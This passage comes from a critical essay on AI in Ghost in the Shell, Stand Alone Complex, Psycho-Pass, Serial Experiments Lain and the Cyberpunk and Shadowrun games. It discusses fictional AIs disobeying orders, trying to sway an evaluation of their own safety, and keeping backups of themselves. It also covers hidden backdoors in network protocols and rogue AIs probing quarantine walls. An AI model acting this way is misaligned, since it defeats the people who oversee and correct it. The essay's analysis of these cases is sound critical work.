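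Moe Sucks reads all this as preparation for a choice that is truly hers. On this view, she was lonely and bored long before, with colleagues who do not share her curiosity, and her distrust of the program is the last of her own doubts. The new being's silly faces, as it tries out its body, suggest that a good deal of her survives. This reading of her character is plausible, but it does not settle whether the choice is hers, because a skilful ghost hacker would leave a victim feeling that the decision was her own, and nobody independent checks. In the film, the program has less time to influence her, and she has private doubts before the two ever speak, so her consent is in that respect easier to believe. In both the film and the series, though, she decides within a single conversation.

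Scholars have argued mostly about what the merger means for Kusanagi's sex. Carl Silvio, in *Refiguring the Radical Cyborg in Mamoru Oshii's Ghost in the Shell* (1999), starts from the philosopher Donna Haraway's hope that the cyborg could loosen fixed ideas of male and female. He finds that the film seems to bear out this hope but returns to an old arrangement in which a mind with a man's voice makes the plan and a woman bears its offspring. Sharalyn Orbaugh's *Sex and the Single Cyborg* (2002) also focuses on reproduction, asking what becomes of sex when bodies no longer produce children. Susan Napier's *Anime from Akira to Princess Mononoke* (2001) is more hopeful, stressing the film's religious imagery and its theme of longing for something beyond the body.

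Silvio's reading fits the 1995 film well and adds to the question of consent, since the Puppet Master has assigned Kusanagi a role in its plan before she hears of it. But the reading depends partly on casting, and for the 2008 reissue Oshii gave the Puppet Master's part to an actress, Yoshiko Sakakibara. The male body in the manga also makes traditional gender roles harder to find there.

### The asylum claim and legal personhood in 2026

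Pope Leo XIV rejected the kind of claim the Puppet Master makes in a speech to the Pontifical Academy for Life on 30 October 2026. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who was there and agrees with him, reproduces the English text in *Report from the Vatican* (2026). "Machines are tools, not persons," the Pope said. Quoting his own encyclical, he added that AIs do not undergo experiences, have no body, feel neither joy nor pain and do not mature through relationships. He warned that granting them rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility and leave people who suffer harm "to confront a faceless entity".

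The Puppet Master would dispute most of the description. It has acquired a body, says it is aware, and wants a relationship so that it can become something more. The Pope was talking about the AI of 2026, so his list would not automatically settle the question for a different kind of machine. If having experiences is what matters, the officials in Section 9's laboratory need a way to find out whether this program has any, and neither the Pope's speech nor the Puppet Master's provides one.

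His warning about responsibility fits the story surprisingly well. Section 6 has hidden behind a faceless entity from the beginning. As long as everyone believes the Puppet Master is a human criminal, nobody asks which ministry ordered the crimes. Nakamura, who had the program built, keeps to this account when he comes to collect the body. He benefits when the program is treated as a person with its own guilt.

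The Puppet Master's asylum claim exposes Nakamura, because the program names itself as Project 2501 in front of Aramaki and Section 9 starts to investigate the project. A law could protect the program as a witness by forbidding Section 6 to delete it, and still hold Section 6 liable for everything the program did on orders. In Neuromancer, the Swiss authorities made a stranger compromise by giving Wintermute limited citizenship while a company still owned its mind. In the 2026 series nobody ever rules on the Puppet Master's request, but the foreign minister has to resign and Section 9 arrests Nakamura.

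## The Tachikoma robots of Stand Alone Complex

The television series *Ghost in the Shell: Stand Alone Complex* (2002–2005) takes place in a world where the Puppet Master never appeared. Its director, Kenji Kamiyama, explored whether a machine can have a ghost mainly through the Tachikomas, nine talkative blue robots that work for Section 9. They provide much of the comedy in the first season, but they also change in ways nobody planned, and Kusanagi has to decide whether to keep them in service. *Ghost Whispers* (Jones, 2020) reports that scholars have written mostly about Oshii's films and very little about the series. Much of the published explanation of the robots therefore comes from Kamiyama.

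### Nine copies of one mind

A Tachikoma is a "think tank", meaning a small tank that can think. It is about the size of a car, has four legs with wheels in the feet, and can climb walls and turn nearly invisible. Its standard weapons are a machine gun and a grenade launcher. It takes orders from people, talks like a curious child and belongs to the state, as Kusanagi's body does.

Every night, Section 9 merges the robots' memories, so all nine start the next day with the same record of what each of them did. Kamiyama calls this parallelization. This is useful in a weapon because a commander can send any of the robots on a mission with the knowledge all of them have gained. In Fujimura (2026), *Mamoru Oshii and Kenji Kamiyama in Conversation for the First Time*, Oshii says that in theory the copying should erase all differences between the robots, and that he finds it compelling that they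 develop personalities anyway.

The differences between the Tachikomas start small. Batou always takes the same robot on assignments and treats it to natural oil, while the others run on synthetic oil. Another likes to read paper books through its optical sensors, although it could download the text. A third has trouble keeping up when the rest discuss what it means to be alive.

### The withdrawal

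In the twelfth episode, "Escape From", Batou's robot switches itself on early one morning and leaves the hangar to look at the city. It meets a girl named Miki, helps her search for her lost dog and tries to understand sadness and death. It also finds a cyberbrain on sale in a market and brings it back to base. The brain contains the ghost of a film director. A technician who connects to it gets lost in the film playing inside, and Kusanagi has to go in after him.

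Once the memories have merged, every Tachikoma remembers Miki, and they later argue about which of them met her. When Batou calls for his own Tachikoma, only one raises a hand. As it leaves with him, it says with quiet surprise that it must have been the one who met her.

In the fifteenth episode, "Machines Désirantes" (French for "desiring machines"), Kusanagi thinks the robots' AI is developing too fast and doubts that it is safe to keep them for combat. The robots vaguely sense this and try a bizarre scheme to win her over. Kusanagi, who has already banned the natural oil, has them disarmed and sent back to the laboratory. Batou dislikes the order but obeys it. Technicians take some of the robots apart for study, and three end up in civilian jobs.

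### Two sacrifices

Near the end of the first season, Section 9 uncovers a corporate scandal that leads to a senior politician. The prime minister needs a popular gesture before an election, so he sends a naval special forces unit to break up Section 9. In the twenty-fifth episode, "Barrage", the three remaining Tachikomas see the attack, leave their jobs without orders and look for Batou. They find him losing a fight with an armoured combat suit. One rescues him and is destroyed, and the other two die in a joint attack to protect him. Kusanagi recovers their memory chips. Her one regret is that she never got to look inside their AI and find out whether they had acquired a ghost. Kodansha's *Ghost*, an official introduction to the term, points out that cyberbrains and machines think with the same electrical signals, so her uncertainty is reasonable.

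In the second season, engineers restore the robots from backups and put them into a new fleet. Kusanagi now limits the compulsory merging to essential data and lets each robot keep its own personality. The robots feel as if they are looking down on themselves from outside, but do not know why. In the episode "PAT.", their inventor, Dr Asuda, reveals that they feel this way because their minds now run on a satellite.

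The season ends with Japanese forces surrounding the island of Dejima, where refugees have declared independence. The Tachikomas discover that an American submarine is about to fire a nuclear missile at the island. Kuze, the refugees' leader, wants people to leave their bodies and live on the network, so Kusanagi orders the robots to find enough network space for the ghosts of three million people, although nobody knows whether the transfer would work. In the last episode, "Endless∞Gig", the Tachikomas disregard the order and steer a satellite into the missile's path. They realise too late that the satellite holds their own minds, but they carry on, and it stops the missile. Proto, another AI working for Section 9, concludes that they had ghosts.

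The robots' sacrifice is slightly less complete than it first appears, because they save copies of their memories in the network space they had gathered for the refugees. They return in the film sequel, *Solid State Society* (2006). In an interview promoting a toy, Tamashii Nations' *ROBOT SPIRITS Tachikoma series commercialization commemoration*, Kamiyama jokes about robots that die once and then return without any trouble.

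### Why do the copies differ?

The most mechanical explanation is the natural oil, which dissolves some of the proteins in the chip that runs the robot's AI. The nightly merging copies memories, so it would not repair a chemical change in one robot's hardware. But only Batou's robot received the oil, and the others changed too.

According to a caption in Fujimura, Batou's affection gave one robot a sense of individuality, and merging then passed the memory of this to the rest. Merging should have kept the fleet uniform, but it spread one machine's anomaly to all nine. The Tachikomas share the weakness that the Puppet Master sees in identical copies, though what spreads among them is a fondness for Batou and an interest in death.

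The last episode of the first season suggests that curiosity allowed the robots to become different from one another. This fits the stray robot and the one that reads, but it doesn't explain why the differences survive each night's merging. In 2026, Kamiyama attributed them to the robots having bodies, saying that once there is a physical form, "differences between individuals inevitably emerge". The scene in which Batou calls for his robot supports this explanation. All nine robots have the memory of Miki, so none of them can tell from the memory which one met her. The robot that did meet her works it out from its place in the world, as the one Batou is calling.

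In *This Is My Body*, an essay published on the franchise's official site, Tazaki (2024) makes a related argument that draws on medieval theology, in which angels have no bodies and know things without having to learn them. A robot that downloads a book and shares it is rather like an angel, but one that reads the paper copy has to spend time on it with its own eyes, and Tazaki argues that this kind of learning makes it an individual. That night, however, the others should also receive its memory of reading. The explanation works only if reading leaves something in the robot that the merging doesn't copy, and the series never quite makes clear what that is.

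Kamiyama had earlier given a more surprising account in Production I.G's *Kenji Kamiyama*, an interview conducted after the second season. He chose the title *Stand Alone Complex* to suggest the dangers of a network on which people share information as if they had lived it. While writing the scripts, he noticed that sharing itself was making the robots into individuals, and he concluded that true individuality stands out only after everyone has shared everything. He compared this to his own career, in which he had tried to copy Oshii completely and, in failing, learned that he was most interested in people.

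This is believable about film directors, who bring different lives to the same material, but less convincing about machines. Two exact copies of a program that receive the same data will stay the same unless chance or their hardware makes them differ. So Kamiyama's later emphasis on bodies is probably the better explanation, and the earlier one describes how differences become visible once they exist.

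### Was Kusanagi right to withdraw them?

One Tachikoma leaves the hangar without permission out of curiosity, and the same curiosity seems to lead three others to look for Batou. If they had been unable to depart from their instructions, they would have stayed at their civilian jobs while he died. But a robot with that ability may also depart from its instructions at a much worse moment.

Tazaki describes a similar problem in human organisations, using the historian Lewis Mumford's idea of the "megamachine", a kingdom or army that uses people as its parts. It needs workers with a sense of self to run smoothly, but that sense of self also allows them to refuse. For this reason, slave owners could never fully remove the threat of revolt. The comparison suits the Tachikomas well, since Section 9 values their initiative but finds that they also show it off duty.

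The withdrawal was sensible given what Kusanagi knew. A combat vehicle had left its base without orders and brought back an object that trapped a member of staff. Its oddities were spreading through the fleet, and nobody understood them well enough to predict how far they would go. The robots also knew that she was judging them and had begun trying to influence her decision, so she could learn less from their good behaviour.

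However, the runaway had hurt nobody, and the robots were thoroughly professional in the field. Kusanagi might have tried something milder, such as suspending the merging so that one robot's peculiarities didn't spread to the others, or using the robots unarmed for surveillance. But she didn't have the whole fleet destroyed, and sending it for study was a reasonable way to find out what had happened.

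The rescue of Batou does not prove her wrong, because she could not have foreseen that her own government would attack Section 9. From the Cabinet's side, three robots that Section 9 had withdrawn as unsafe abandoned their work and attacked troops acting on government orders. By most definitions, that makes them rogue AIs. Viewers forgive the robots because they know that Section 9 is in the right.

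An AI with no visible personality can be just as dangerous, as Section 9 learns in "Natural Enemy", the fourth episode of the second season. The pilot of an attack helicopter dies of a heart attack during an exercise, and its AI refuses an order to return to its ship. It assumes it is under attack and takes control of other aircraft. Over a district full of refugees, it fires on anything it classes as a threat, probably because it is still receiving signals from the dead pilot's cyberbrain. The incident happens well after the withdrawal, so Kusanagi could not have taken it into account, but it suggests that replacing the Tachikomas with duller machines would not have solved her problem.

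Kusanagi's later decision to give the restored robots more independence is harder to defend. They had shown great loyalty once, but she still had not examined their minds, and their loyalty was mainly to a man who had spoiled one of them. Someone else could easily have gained similar influence over them. Dr Asuda, who wanted recognition for his work, had secretly added a program that made the robots instinctively remember him. Kusanagi ordered him to remove it. His motive was harmless, but a designer who wanted to control Section 9's weapons could have used the same method.

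### The ending was planned

Kamiyama wrote the Tachikomas to turn out loyal. He told Tamashii Nations that he had prepared the last episode from the beginning. Everyone took the robots for pets, and he deliberately hid that they were central to the story. He also recalled that people at the time expected AI to be a new enemy of humankind.

The robots' design helped him. In a 2005 answer quoted in the forum thread *Kenji Kamiyama and Mitsuhisa Ishikawa Q&A Transcript*, he says that a Tachikoma is basically three balls, and that people find round things cute, as they do babies. The plot is familiar too. Tazaki points out that stories often have a minor character die to save the main ones, and compares the robots to Black Widow in the *Avengers* films and to the android in *Blade Runner* who spares the man sent to kill him.

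None of this depends on how a curious machine would really behave. Kamiyama could have kept the oil, the merging and the debates about death, hardly changed the earlier episodes, and still written robots that lock Batou up to keep him safe. Because the earlier events fit either ending, the loyal one isn't evidence that divergence is safe, only that a writer can make it turn out well.

Tazaki reads the second sacrifice as a defence of bodily life against Kuze's plan, because the robots save the refugees as physical people. That describes the result fairly, but the robots staked three million lives on hitting a missile with a satellite, and they put their own backups in the space reserved for the refugees. If they had missed, people would remember an AI that ignored a direct order during a nuclear attack and saved itself.

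Kamiyama does not seem to have thought of the robots as a prediction of real AI. He told Oshii in March 2026 that he had expected it to assert its autonomy, and perhaps even declare that it meant to dominate humanity. He was a little disappointed that it had become what he called "a highly sophisticated search tool".

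## Rule by algorithm in Psycho-Pass and a network god in Serial Experiments Lain

Production I.G, the studio behind *Stand Alone Complex*, also made *Psycho-Pass* (2012–2013), another series about police in a future Japan. It is set in 2112, when Japan has closed its borders and most people seem content. The officers rarely have to decide how far to trust their machines, as Section 9 did, because a computer network called the Sibyl System tells them whom to arrest and whom to kill. Sibyl also assigns citizens their jobs.

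In a doctoral dissertation for the University of Szeged, Hamrouni quotes the police chief, Joshu Kasei, saying that people now "ask for Sibyl's judgement rather than agonize over it". The scriptwriter Makoto Fukami said that Gen Urobuchi, who created the concept, meant it as more than "a mere dystopia" and wanted to explore how such technology would affect every part of life (Morrissy, 2020, *Psycho-Pass Writer, AI Researcher Discuss Fact vs. Fiction of Sibyl System*).

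### From a scan to a shot

A person's Psycho-Pass is a constantly updated record of their mental state. It includes a Hue, which is a colour that shows stress, and a Crime Coefficient, which is a number that stands for the person's likelihood of committing a crime. The police procedure has four steps:

1. Scanners and drones all over the city read the mental state of everyone who passes.
2. If a reading is too high, the Public Safety Bureau sends a team. Inspectors lead it. Under them work Enforcers, who are themselves latent criminals, meaning people whose own scores are over the limit.
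3. An officer aims a Dominator, a gun that works only for registered users and normally only while connected to Sibyl. The gun scans the target again, and Sibyl calculates a new coefficient.
4. Below 100, the trigger stays locked. From 100 to 299, the gun paralyses. From 300, it kills, usually by making the target explode.

These bands come from Psycho-Pass Wiki's *Crime Coefficient*. Some fan descriptions put the lethal threshold above 300, but the title of the second series' opening episode includes the figures "299/300", which places it between those two numbers. The process doesn't check whether the target has done anything, and no court reviews the result.

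The first episode shows the procedure applied to Nobuo Okura, who says he has spent his life trying not to upset anyone. When a street scanner flags him, he concludes that he will never get a job or marry. He kidnaps a woman, Chika Shimazu, assaults her and announces that he will now do whatever he wants. Psycho-Pass Wiki gives his first reading as 126.3. By the time an Enforcer finds him, it has risen to 193.6, a score that allows only paralysis, and the shot fails because he has taken stimulants. He runs, his score passes 300, and another Enforcer, Shinya Kogami, kills him.

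The team then scans the victim, Shimazu, whose score rises from 110 to 162.9 and is over 300 by the time Kogami aims at her. Akane Tsunemori, an Inspector on her first day, paralyses Kogami to stop him, which the gun permits because he is a latent criminal too. She talks to Shimazu until her score drops, but a senior Inspector arrives and paralyses Shimazu anyway.

No part of the system has malfunctioned. The coefficient reflects a person's state of mind at one moment and cannot distinguish a rapist's intentions from his victim's terror. The police also raise the coefficient while measuring it, since most people become more agitated when someone points a gun at them. Okura committed a crime after the scanner flagged him, but that does not show the scanner was right, since he says he gave up on obeying the law because he was flagged.

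### The man who scores zero

Shogo Makishima plans murders and gives other people the means to commit them. He is "criminally asymptomatic", the series' term for someone whose score stays low whatever he does. In the eleventh episode, Akane corners him while he is holding her friend Yuki. Her Dominator reads his coefficient aloud as he prepares to cut Yuki's throat. It falls from 48 to zero, as Lost in Anime's *Psycho-Pass* describes, so the trigger stays locked. Makishima has given Akane a shotgun that needs no permission to fire, but she can't bring herself to kill him with it.

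Makishima attributes his immunity to the scan to free will. A more mundane explanation is that the scan detects inner disturbance, and killing does not disturb him. Kogami suspects that Makishima rebels because he feels rejected by a system that cannot detect what he is.

Makishima later distributes helmets that copy the low scores of innocent people nearby. A man wearing one kills a woman in a busy street without setting off an alarm. More attacks follow, and frightened citizens turn violent in the name of self-defence. Engineers could presumably solve this fairly ordinary security problem by checking that each reading comes from the person in front of the scanner. A better scanner would not help with Makishima himself, because his readings are accurate but have nothing to do with whether he is dangerous.

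### Who is inside Sibyl

Sibyl is a network of human brains, though the public believes it is an impartial machine. The brains come from criminally asymptomatic people, including at least one serial killer. The brains also operate Kasei, who has an artificial body. After the police capture Makishima, Kasei invites him to join the network. He replies that he would rather be a player in the game than an umpire, and escapes.

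In the twentieth episode, Sibyl tells Akane that it can "entrust management of the system to those who deviate from the system" (quoted in Angry Anime Bitches' *Psycho-Pass Episode 20*, 2013). It argues that any rule for judging minds will fail on some of them, and that those minds can see what the rule misses. SF Encyclopedia's *Psycho-Pass* adds that their lack of ordinary feeling supposedly offsets the system's weaknesses. In *A Glitch in the System*, Holthaus (2023) agrees at least that such exceptions are part of how any system works rather than accidents from outside.

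Recruiting the asymptomatic makes some sense, since companies hire burglars to test locks and hackers to test software, but Sibyl also lets its recruits decide who goes to prison. Anime Feminist's *No Rest for the Wicked* points out a contradiction as well, since Sibyl judges everyone else before they act but judges the asymptomatic by what their brains could contribute. Recruitment also makes the public record look better without improving the scanners, because each murderer who joins is one fewer visible scanner failure.

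The brains can also waive the thresholds that restrain officers from firing. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *The Gates of Judgment*, when the Enforcer Shusei Kagari discovers what Sibyl is, Kasei forces a Dominator out of its paralysing mode and into the one officers use against vehicles and armour, and kills him. Later, Sibyl sets Akane's gun to paralyse anyone, regardless of score.

Whether Sibyl counts as an AI is therefore debatable. The series is more about people who rule by pretending to be a machine than about rule by actual machines. Most captured minds in cyberpunk are tools, like the Dixie Flatline in *Neuromancer*, but the brains that make up Sibyl are in charge.

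### Can the system judge itself?

The second series (2014) raises this question through Kirito Kamui, who survived a plane crash because surgeons rebuilt him from the bodies of many other people. The scanners are designed to detect one mind in one body, so they do not register him. He argues that Sibyl cannot judge itself or any other group.

His challenge leaves Sibyl with two bad options. If it refuses to score groups, Kamui, who is in a sense a group, remains outside the law, and Sibyl can no longer claim to judge everyone. If it agrees, it has to score itself, and a collection of murderers' brains may well be over the limit. Akane leads Kamui to the brains, and he aims a Dominator at them. According to Psycho-Pass Wiki's *What Color?*, Sibyl authorises collective scores and then destroys some of its own brains to lower its coefficient. Collective scoring also lets it judge Kamui, who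 is killed with a Dominator.

Sibyl accepted a judgement that led to the deaths of some of its own members, which few governments have done. But it also carried out the scan, set the standard for passing and chose which brains to remove, with Akane as almost the only outside witness. An independent inspector might have asked why any of the brains should stay.

The new rule is dangerous as well, because a harmless person can now belong to a group with a high score. The 2023 film *Psycho-Pass: Providence* extends group scoring to entire communities with a "Conflict Coefficient". In the third series (2019), a secret organisation called Bifrost exploits the opposite weakness. It splits its crimes into small jobs for vulnerable people, many of them immigrants, who don't know what the jobs are for. Their minds stay clear, so Sibyl doesn't detect the crimes. Gibson's Turing Registry, which lists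 AIs one by one, has a similar gap.

### What legal scholars make of it

Hourigan (2018), in *The symptoms of the just*, reads the first two series of *Psycho-Pass* as depicting law after the courts have gone. Power has moved to surveillance, which coerces people into complying, and no settled legal doctrine remains for deciding who is morally accountable for the violence. Hourigan also treats Sibyl as a kind of legal formalism, the mechanical application of rules, that has become detached from social recognition, roughly people's acceptance of the law as their own. Wider public awareness would therefore always threaten Sibyl. This explains Kagari's death well, since he had threatened nobody but knew too much.

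*Law and Algorithmic Futures in Psycho-Pass* (Siddiqui, 2026) starts from the idea that law and technology both serve to make the future predictable. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes wrote in 1897 that law consists of predictions of what courts will do. Writing about the film *Minority Report*, the legal scholar William MacNeil observed that police who predict crimes do away with the courts and predict the facts directly. Siddiqui sees Sibyl as the end point of this development, with far more computing power.

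Siddiqui also finds a little freedom in the procedure, because a human being still has to pull the trigger. Akane calms people down so that she can paralyse them instead of killing them. In *Psycho-Pass 3: First Inspector* (2020), Inspector Arata Shindo refuses Sibyl's order to kill a man, and Sibyl accepts an arrest instead. The officers are therefore more than parts of a machine, but their freedom is mostly the freedom to be more merciful than Sibyl wants. Without its help, they can't stop someone it considers harmless.

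Siddiqui less convincingly suggests that most of the villains stand for a liberating politics. Makishima wants people to choose for themselves, but he denies that choice to the people he kills. SF Encyclopedia is fairer in calling his arguments for destroying Sibyl sound and his methods despicable.

Akane believes that "the law doesn't protect people, people protect the law". She sees law as the accumulated wish of many generations to live decently, which survives only if people keep making an effort. She accepts that society currently needs Sibyl but not that Sibyl is just. She agrees to bring Makishima in alive if Sibyl cancels an order to execute Kogami, who has left the force to hunt Makishima. Kogami gets to Makishima first and shoots him with an old revolver. Akane tells Sibyl that somebody will one day switch it off. But her reform depends on keeping the brains secret, and as long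 as she does, the public cannot take part in protecting the law as she says it must.

### Real risk scores

In *Is Justice Just Data?*, Lee (2025) compares the Crime Coefficient with COMPAS, a program that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and finds the parallels alarming. Both assign a person a number that stands for future crime, but they differ greatly in what the number means and what the person can do about it.

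COMPAS scores defendants from one to ten, using their criminal records and answers to a questionnaire. A high score means that people with similar records and answers have reoffended more often than others. Many people with high scores never reoffend, and researchers can follow them and count the errors. According to *Mindless happiness* (Cervelli, 2025), Sibyl's coefficient also begins as a probability. But the Dominator kills at 300, as if the number were a fact about the person it is aimed at. Nobody can work out how often the number is wrong, because nobody can observe what the people killed would have done.

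Unlike Okura, a defendant can also challenge a real score in court. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Eric Loomis argued before the Wisconsin Supreme Court that a judge had violated his rights by considering his COMPAS score, because the program's maker kept the formula secret. He lost, but the court ruled that a score must not decide whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that judges must receive written warnings about its limits.

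The right to contest a score is less useful when the formula is secret. Real systems can also produce something like Okura's spiral. Siddiqui notes that predictive policing blurs the difference between arrests and offences. Police who patrol one district heavily make more arrests there, and a program trained on those arrests will send them back.

The protection also comes from the courts, not the software. Morrissy mentions that Human Rights Watch has criticized the Chinese authorities for using predictive policing to detain people pre-emptively in Xinjiang. That practice is much closer to Sibyl than anything in Wisconsin. By contrast, since February 2025 the European Union's AI Act has banned systems that use only profiling or personality traits to predict whether a person will commit a crime, which is a fair description of the Crime Coefficient.

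### The god in the protocol

*Serial Experiments Lain* (1998), directed by Ryūtarō Nakamura and written by Chiaki J. Konaka, imagines a network god who rules without holding office. Lain Iwakura, a shy schoolgirl with little interest in computers, receives an email from a classmate who has killed herself. The classmate writes that she has only given up her body and that there is a god in the Wired, the worldwide communications network that people enter through computers called Navis. As Lain spends more time in the Wired, bolder versions of herself appear without her knowledge, and one spreads a humiliating secret about her friend Alice.

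The god is Masami Eiri, a former researcher at Tachibana General Laboratories. While working on Protocol Seven, the next version of the rules that computers use to exchange data, he secretly added code meant to connect human minds to the Wired without any device, through a natural electromagnetic resonance of the Earth. He also put his own mind into the network. Tachibana dismissed him, and he died on a railway line soon afterwards, but his mind survived in the Wired.

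The resonance is fantasy, but the protocol is a clever hiding place. Every machine has to follow it to communicate, so Eiri is present wherever there is a connection, and nobody can remove him by raiding a building. Real attackers have tried something similar on a smaller scale. In 2024, a software engineer noticed that logins were taking about half a second too long and discovered that a trusted volunteer had hidden a back door in XZ Utils, a compression tool that many Linux systems use. Anyone could read the code, which made the fault much easier to trace. In Lain, Tachibana apparently didn't check Eiri's work until it was too late.

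Eiri bases his claim to be a god not only on his access but also on his worshippers, a group of hackers called the Knights of the Eastern Calculus. After Lain publishes their names, agents kill some of the Knights and others kill themselves. Eiri is untroubled because he still counts on Lain. He tells her that she began in the Wired and that her purpose is to break down the wall between the network and the physical world. If he is right, she is closer to an AI than he is, though he has good reasons to lie to her.

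Eiri's code should still work without the Knights' worship, but he can be a god only if others treat him as one. The loa in *Count Zero* likewise take their shapes from what their believers already have. Belief also has practical force in *Lain*, because the boundary between memory and reality has grown thin. Eiri needs Lain to accept his account of the world before he can finish changing it.

Alice is the main reason Eiri fails. While he is insisting that bodies are unnecessary, she comes to Lain's house and places Lain's hand over her heart so that Lain can feel it beating. Lain then asks Eiri who gave him his position and suggests that he was only filling in until someone else came along. Enraged, he tries to prove his power by giving himself a physical body. The body is a monstrous mass of flesh, and Lain crushes it under the computer equipment in her room.

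The fight leaves Alice terrified. Lain decides that her presence has caused the harm and removes herself from everyone's memory. In the world that follows, the classmate who had died is alive and Eiri is a disgruntled office worker. Years later, Alice meets Lain on a street and has only a faint feeling that they know each other.

Lain's reset is the greatest use of power in the series, even though it is usually taken as her refusal to be a god. She does give up her family, her friend and any chance of worship, but she also rewrites the memory of every human being without asking, which is ghost hacking on a scale the Puppet Master never attempted. She can still go wherever she likes, and nobody who has forgotten her can object if she rewrites their memories again, so the happy outcome depends entirely on her character.

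### Office and infrastructure

Everyone in *Psycho-Pass* knows that Sibyl rules, and the only secret is that it consists of human brains. It governs through ministries, job assignments and armed officers, so each decision passes through a person who might hesitate and affects someone who could in principle demand a reason. Reformers could therefore start by restoring the courts, publishing the error rates or telling the public about the brains.

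Eiri needs no officers, and people under his influence may not know that anything has happened to them. They receive no verdict to appeal, so courts would be of little use. Engineers who can read the protocol would have to replace it before the whole world depended on it. In *Deus Ex* (2000), the AI Helios offers to govern openly from inside the communications network, which would combine both kinds of power.

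Sibyl kills to keep its secret because its authority depends on people thinking it is a machine. Eiri was better hidden, and might have stayed in the protocol indefinitely if he had not wanted people to know he was there.

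## Quarantined AIs in the Cyberpunk and Shadowrun games

In *Serial Experiments Lain*, Eiri hides in a protocol that every computer has to use. The hacker Rache Bartmoss uses a similar trick to wreck the world's network in *Cyberpunk*, a tabletop role-playing game that began in 1988. The survivors eventually wall off the ruins and the AIs in them. In *Shadowrun*, which appeared in 1989, a company relies instead on a secret code that can kill its AI. The wall and the code both fail, for different reasons.

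### What a rulebook has to settle

In a tabletop role-playing game, players say what their characters do, and a gamemaster uses dice and a rulebook to decide what happens. Gibson could leave it unclear whether every AI in *Neuromancer* has a weapon wired to it. A rulebook has less room for such ambiguity, because a player may try to break into an AI's hiding place, and the gamemaster will need to know what is in the way, who may go through and what the attempt requires. *Cyberpunk RED* (Pondsmith, Hutt et al., 2020) even lists prices for the hacker's portable computer. A poor one costs 100 eurobucks and has five slots for programs and hardware, while an excellent one costs 1,000 and has nine.

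Players also look for gaps. Mike Pondsmith, who designed the original game, writes in the foreword that by 2013 players had "done everything, fought everything", and even climbed a corporate tower to hit the owner.

Games can therefore show how safeguards might fail when many ingenious people attack them, but publishers also break them for their own reasons. Pondsmith needed to reset a world his players had used up and prepare it for a video game. The introduction to WizKids' *System Failure* (2005), a *Shadowrun* book about the collapse of the game's network, explains that the next edition required new network technology. It also leaves the gamemaster to decide which of the characters' rumours are true.

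Video games give players less freedom than tabletop games. Paweł Sasko, the lead quest designer of *Cyberpunk 2077*, called cyberspace "a storytelling tool" in an interview for *Cyberspace Is One Of Cyberpunk 2077's Greatest Mysteries* (Wallace, 2020). Players enter it only at set points in the plot, so they can't test its defences as tabletop players can.

### How Bartmoss ruined the old network

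In the game's history, engineers redesign the network, called the NET, in 2014 around a new standard that lets everyone who visits the same place in it see the same thing. Months earlier, Bartmoss had put a back door, disguised as a pornographic cartoon, on the computer of Manny Ihara, one of the designers. He uses the back door to add a virus, the DataKrash, to the new standard, so every computer that joins the NET installs the virus too.

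Bartmoss's death triggers the virus. Assassins kill him in 2022, during a war between two huge security companies, Arasaka and Militech, and the virus activates two weeks later. At first it changes a few files. Soon it is erasing and rewriting records everywhere, and the United States government goes from solvent to bankrupt in minutes. The virus reaches 78.2 percent of the NET. Removing it would require stripping the operating system out of practically every computer on Earth.

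Bartmoss also leaves behind the R.A.B.I.D.s, killer programs that resemble him. They first attack the companies he hated. With nobody to restrain them, they come to hate everyone they meet and multiply into the hundreds of thousands.

NetWatch, the police force of the NET, tries to stop the damage but fails. In the rulebook's timeline, it became a worldwide body under an American and European treaty in 2013, nine years before the virus became active, though TheGamer says the United Nations created it after the attack. On 5 March 2023, NetWatch's leader shuts down the protocols that let computers reach cyberspace.

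For a long time after that, people contain the AIs mainly by not connecting anything to them. In the 2030s, rebuilt cities start local networks with few or no links between them. Messages between cities travel by courier or in hourly bursts over salvaged phone lines. NetWatch's main job is to rescue hackers who have found a back door into the old NET and are being torn apart there.

This crude quarantine is probably the safest in the game, although some AIs still get into the networks of ruined cities. But it is extremely inconvenient, because live conversation between cities requires a contract with an expensive satellite company and everything the old NET held is out of reach. The Blackwall is an attempt to restore some of the connection.

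### What lives in the ruins

Pondsmith and colleagues complain that people in their world put all machine minds into one ominous box marked "AIs". They distinguish three kinds:

- Copies of people, most of whom Arasaka made by force with a program called Soulkiller. They gather in abandoned computer systems and mostly want to be left alone.
- AIs that came into existence by accident, when a complicated program turned out to be able to think. Some are almost human and others completely alien. They need computers to live in, and will steal the space or kill for it. The R.A.B.I.D.s belong to this group.
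- Transcendental AIs, which nobody made. They emerged from operating systems that covered whole regions of the old NET. They are too large for most people to talk to, and nobody knows what they want.

A wall around the old NET shuts in all three, confining a murdered programmer who wants a quiet place to exist with programs that hunt people for sport. NetWatch might defend this as the only practical rule, since a guard at the border could hardly tell a frightened copy of a person from something imitating one. The rule is still harsh on the copies, who did nothing to deserve it.

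### Is the Blackwall itself an AI?

*Cyberpunk RED* is set in 2045, when the wall is still a secret project. It is called the Black Wall and appears in no official document. NetWatch is building it with the Transcendental AIs, which it fears more than any other AIs, and with Alt Cunningham, a programmer who now exists only as a copy. Alt also acts as go-between in NetWatch's negotiations with the AIs.

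By 2077 the Blackwall is in place. According to the fan-written Cyberpunk Wiki, NetWatch built it as an AI that closes off contaminated parts of the network with black ice, and the rogue AIs constantly probe it for weaknesses. The wiki reports as a rumour that AIs helped to build the wall, but the rulebook treats this as fact.

The claim that the wall is itself an AI has weaker support. The rulebook's passage on the project names the builders but doesn't explain what they are building. The claim is plausible, since a fixed barrier would have trouble holding back AIs that study it constantly. If it is true, NetWatch still hasn't solved the problem of control, because the human network depends on the continued loyalty of one very capable AI that other AIs helped design.

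NetWatch also faces human opponents. In *Cyberpunk 2077*, the Voodoo Boys, a gang of highly skilled hackers, want to contact the free AIs beyond the wall. According to Wallace, they expect contact to extend their power over the network and give them an advantage over NetWatch. Their leader, Maman Brigitte, shares her name with one of the loa in *Mona Lisa Overdrive*. Unlike Gibson's priests, who deal with spirits already among them, the Voodoo Boys have to break a quarantine to reach the AIs.

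Some AIs may be getting through the wall anyway. In one side story, somebody is rewriting the memories of Jefferson Peralez, a candidate for mayor, and the game hints that rogue AIs are responsible without confirming it.

### Songbird and the price of crossing

The expansion *Phantom Liberty* (2023) is about a government that breaks the quarantine. Song So Mi, known as Songbird, is a hacker who works for Rosalind Myers, the President of the New United States and a former head of Militech. Myers has repeatedly had her reach through the Blackwall because the AIs beyond it can destroy targets that no human hacker could. Each time, something of the AIs gets into Songbird's implants and mind. When the story begins, she is losing her memory and dying.

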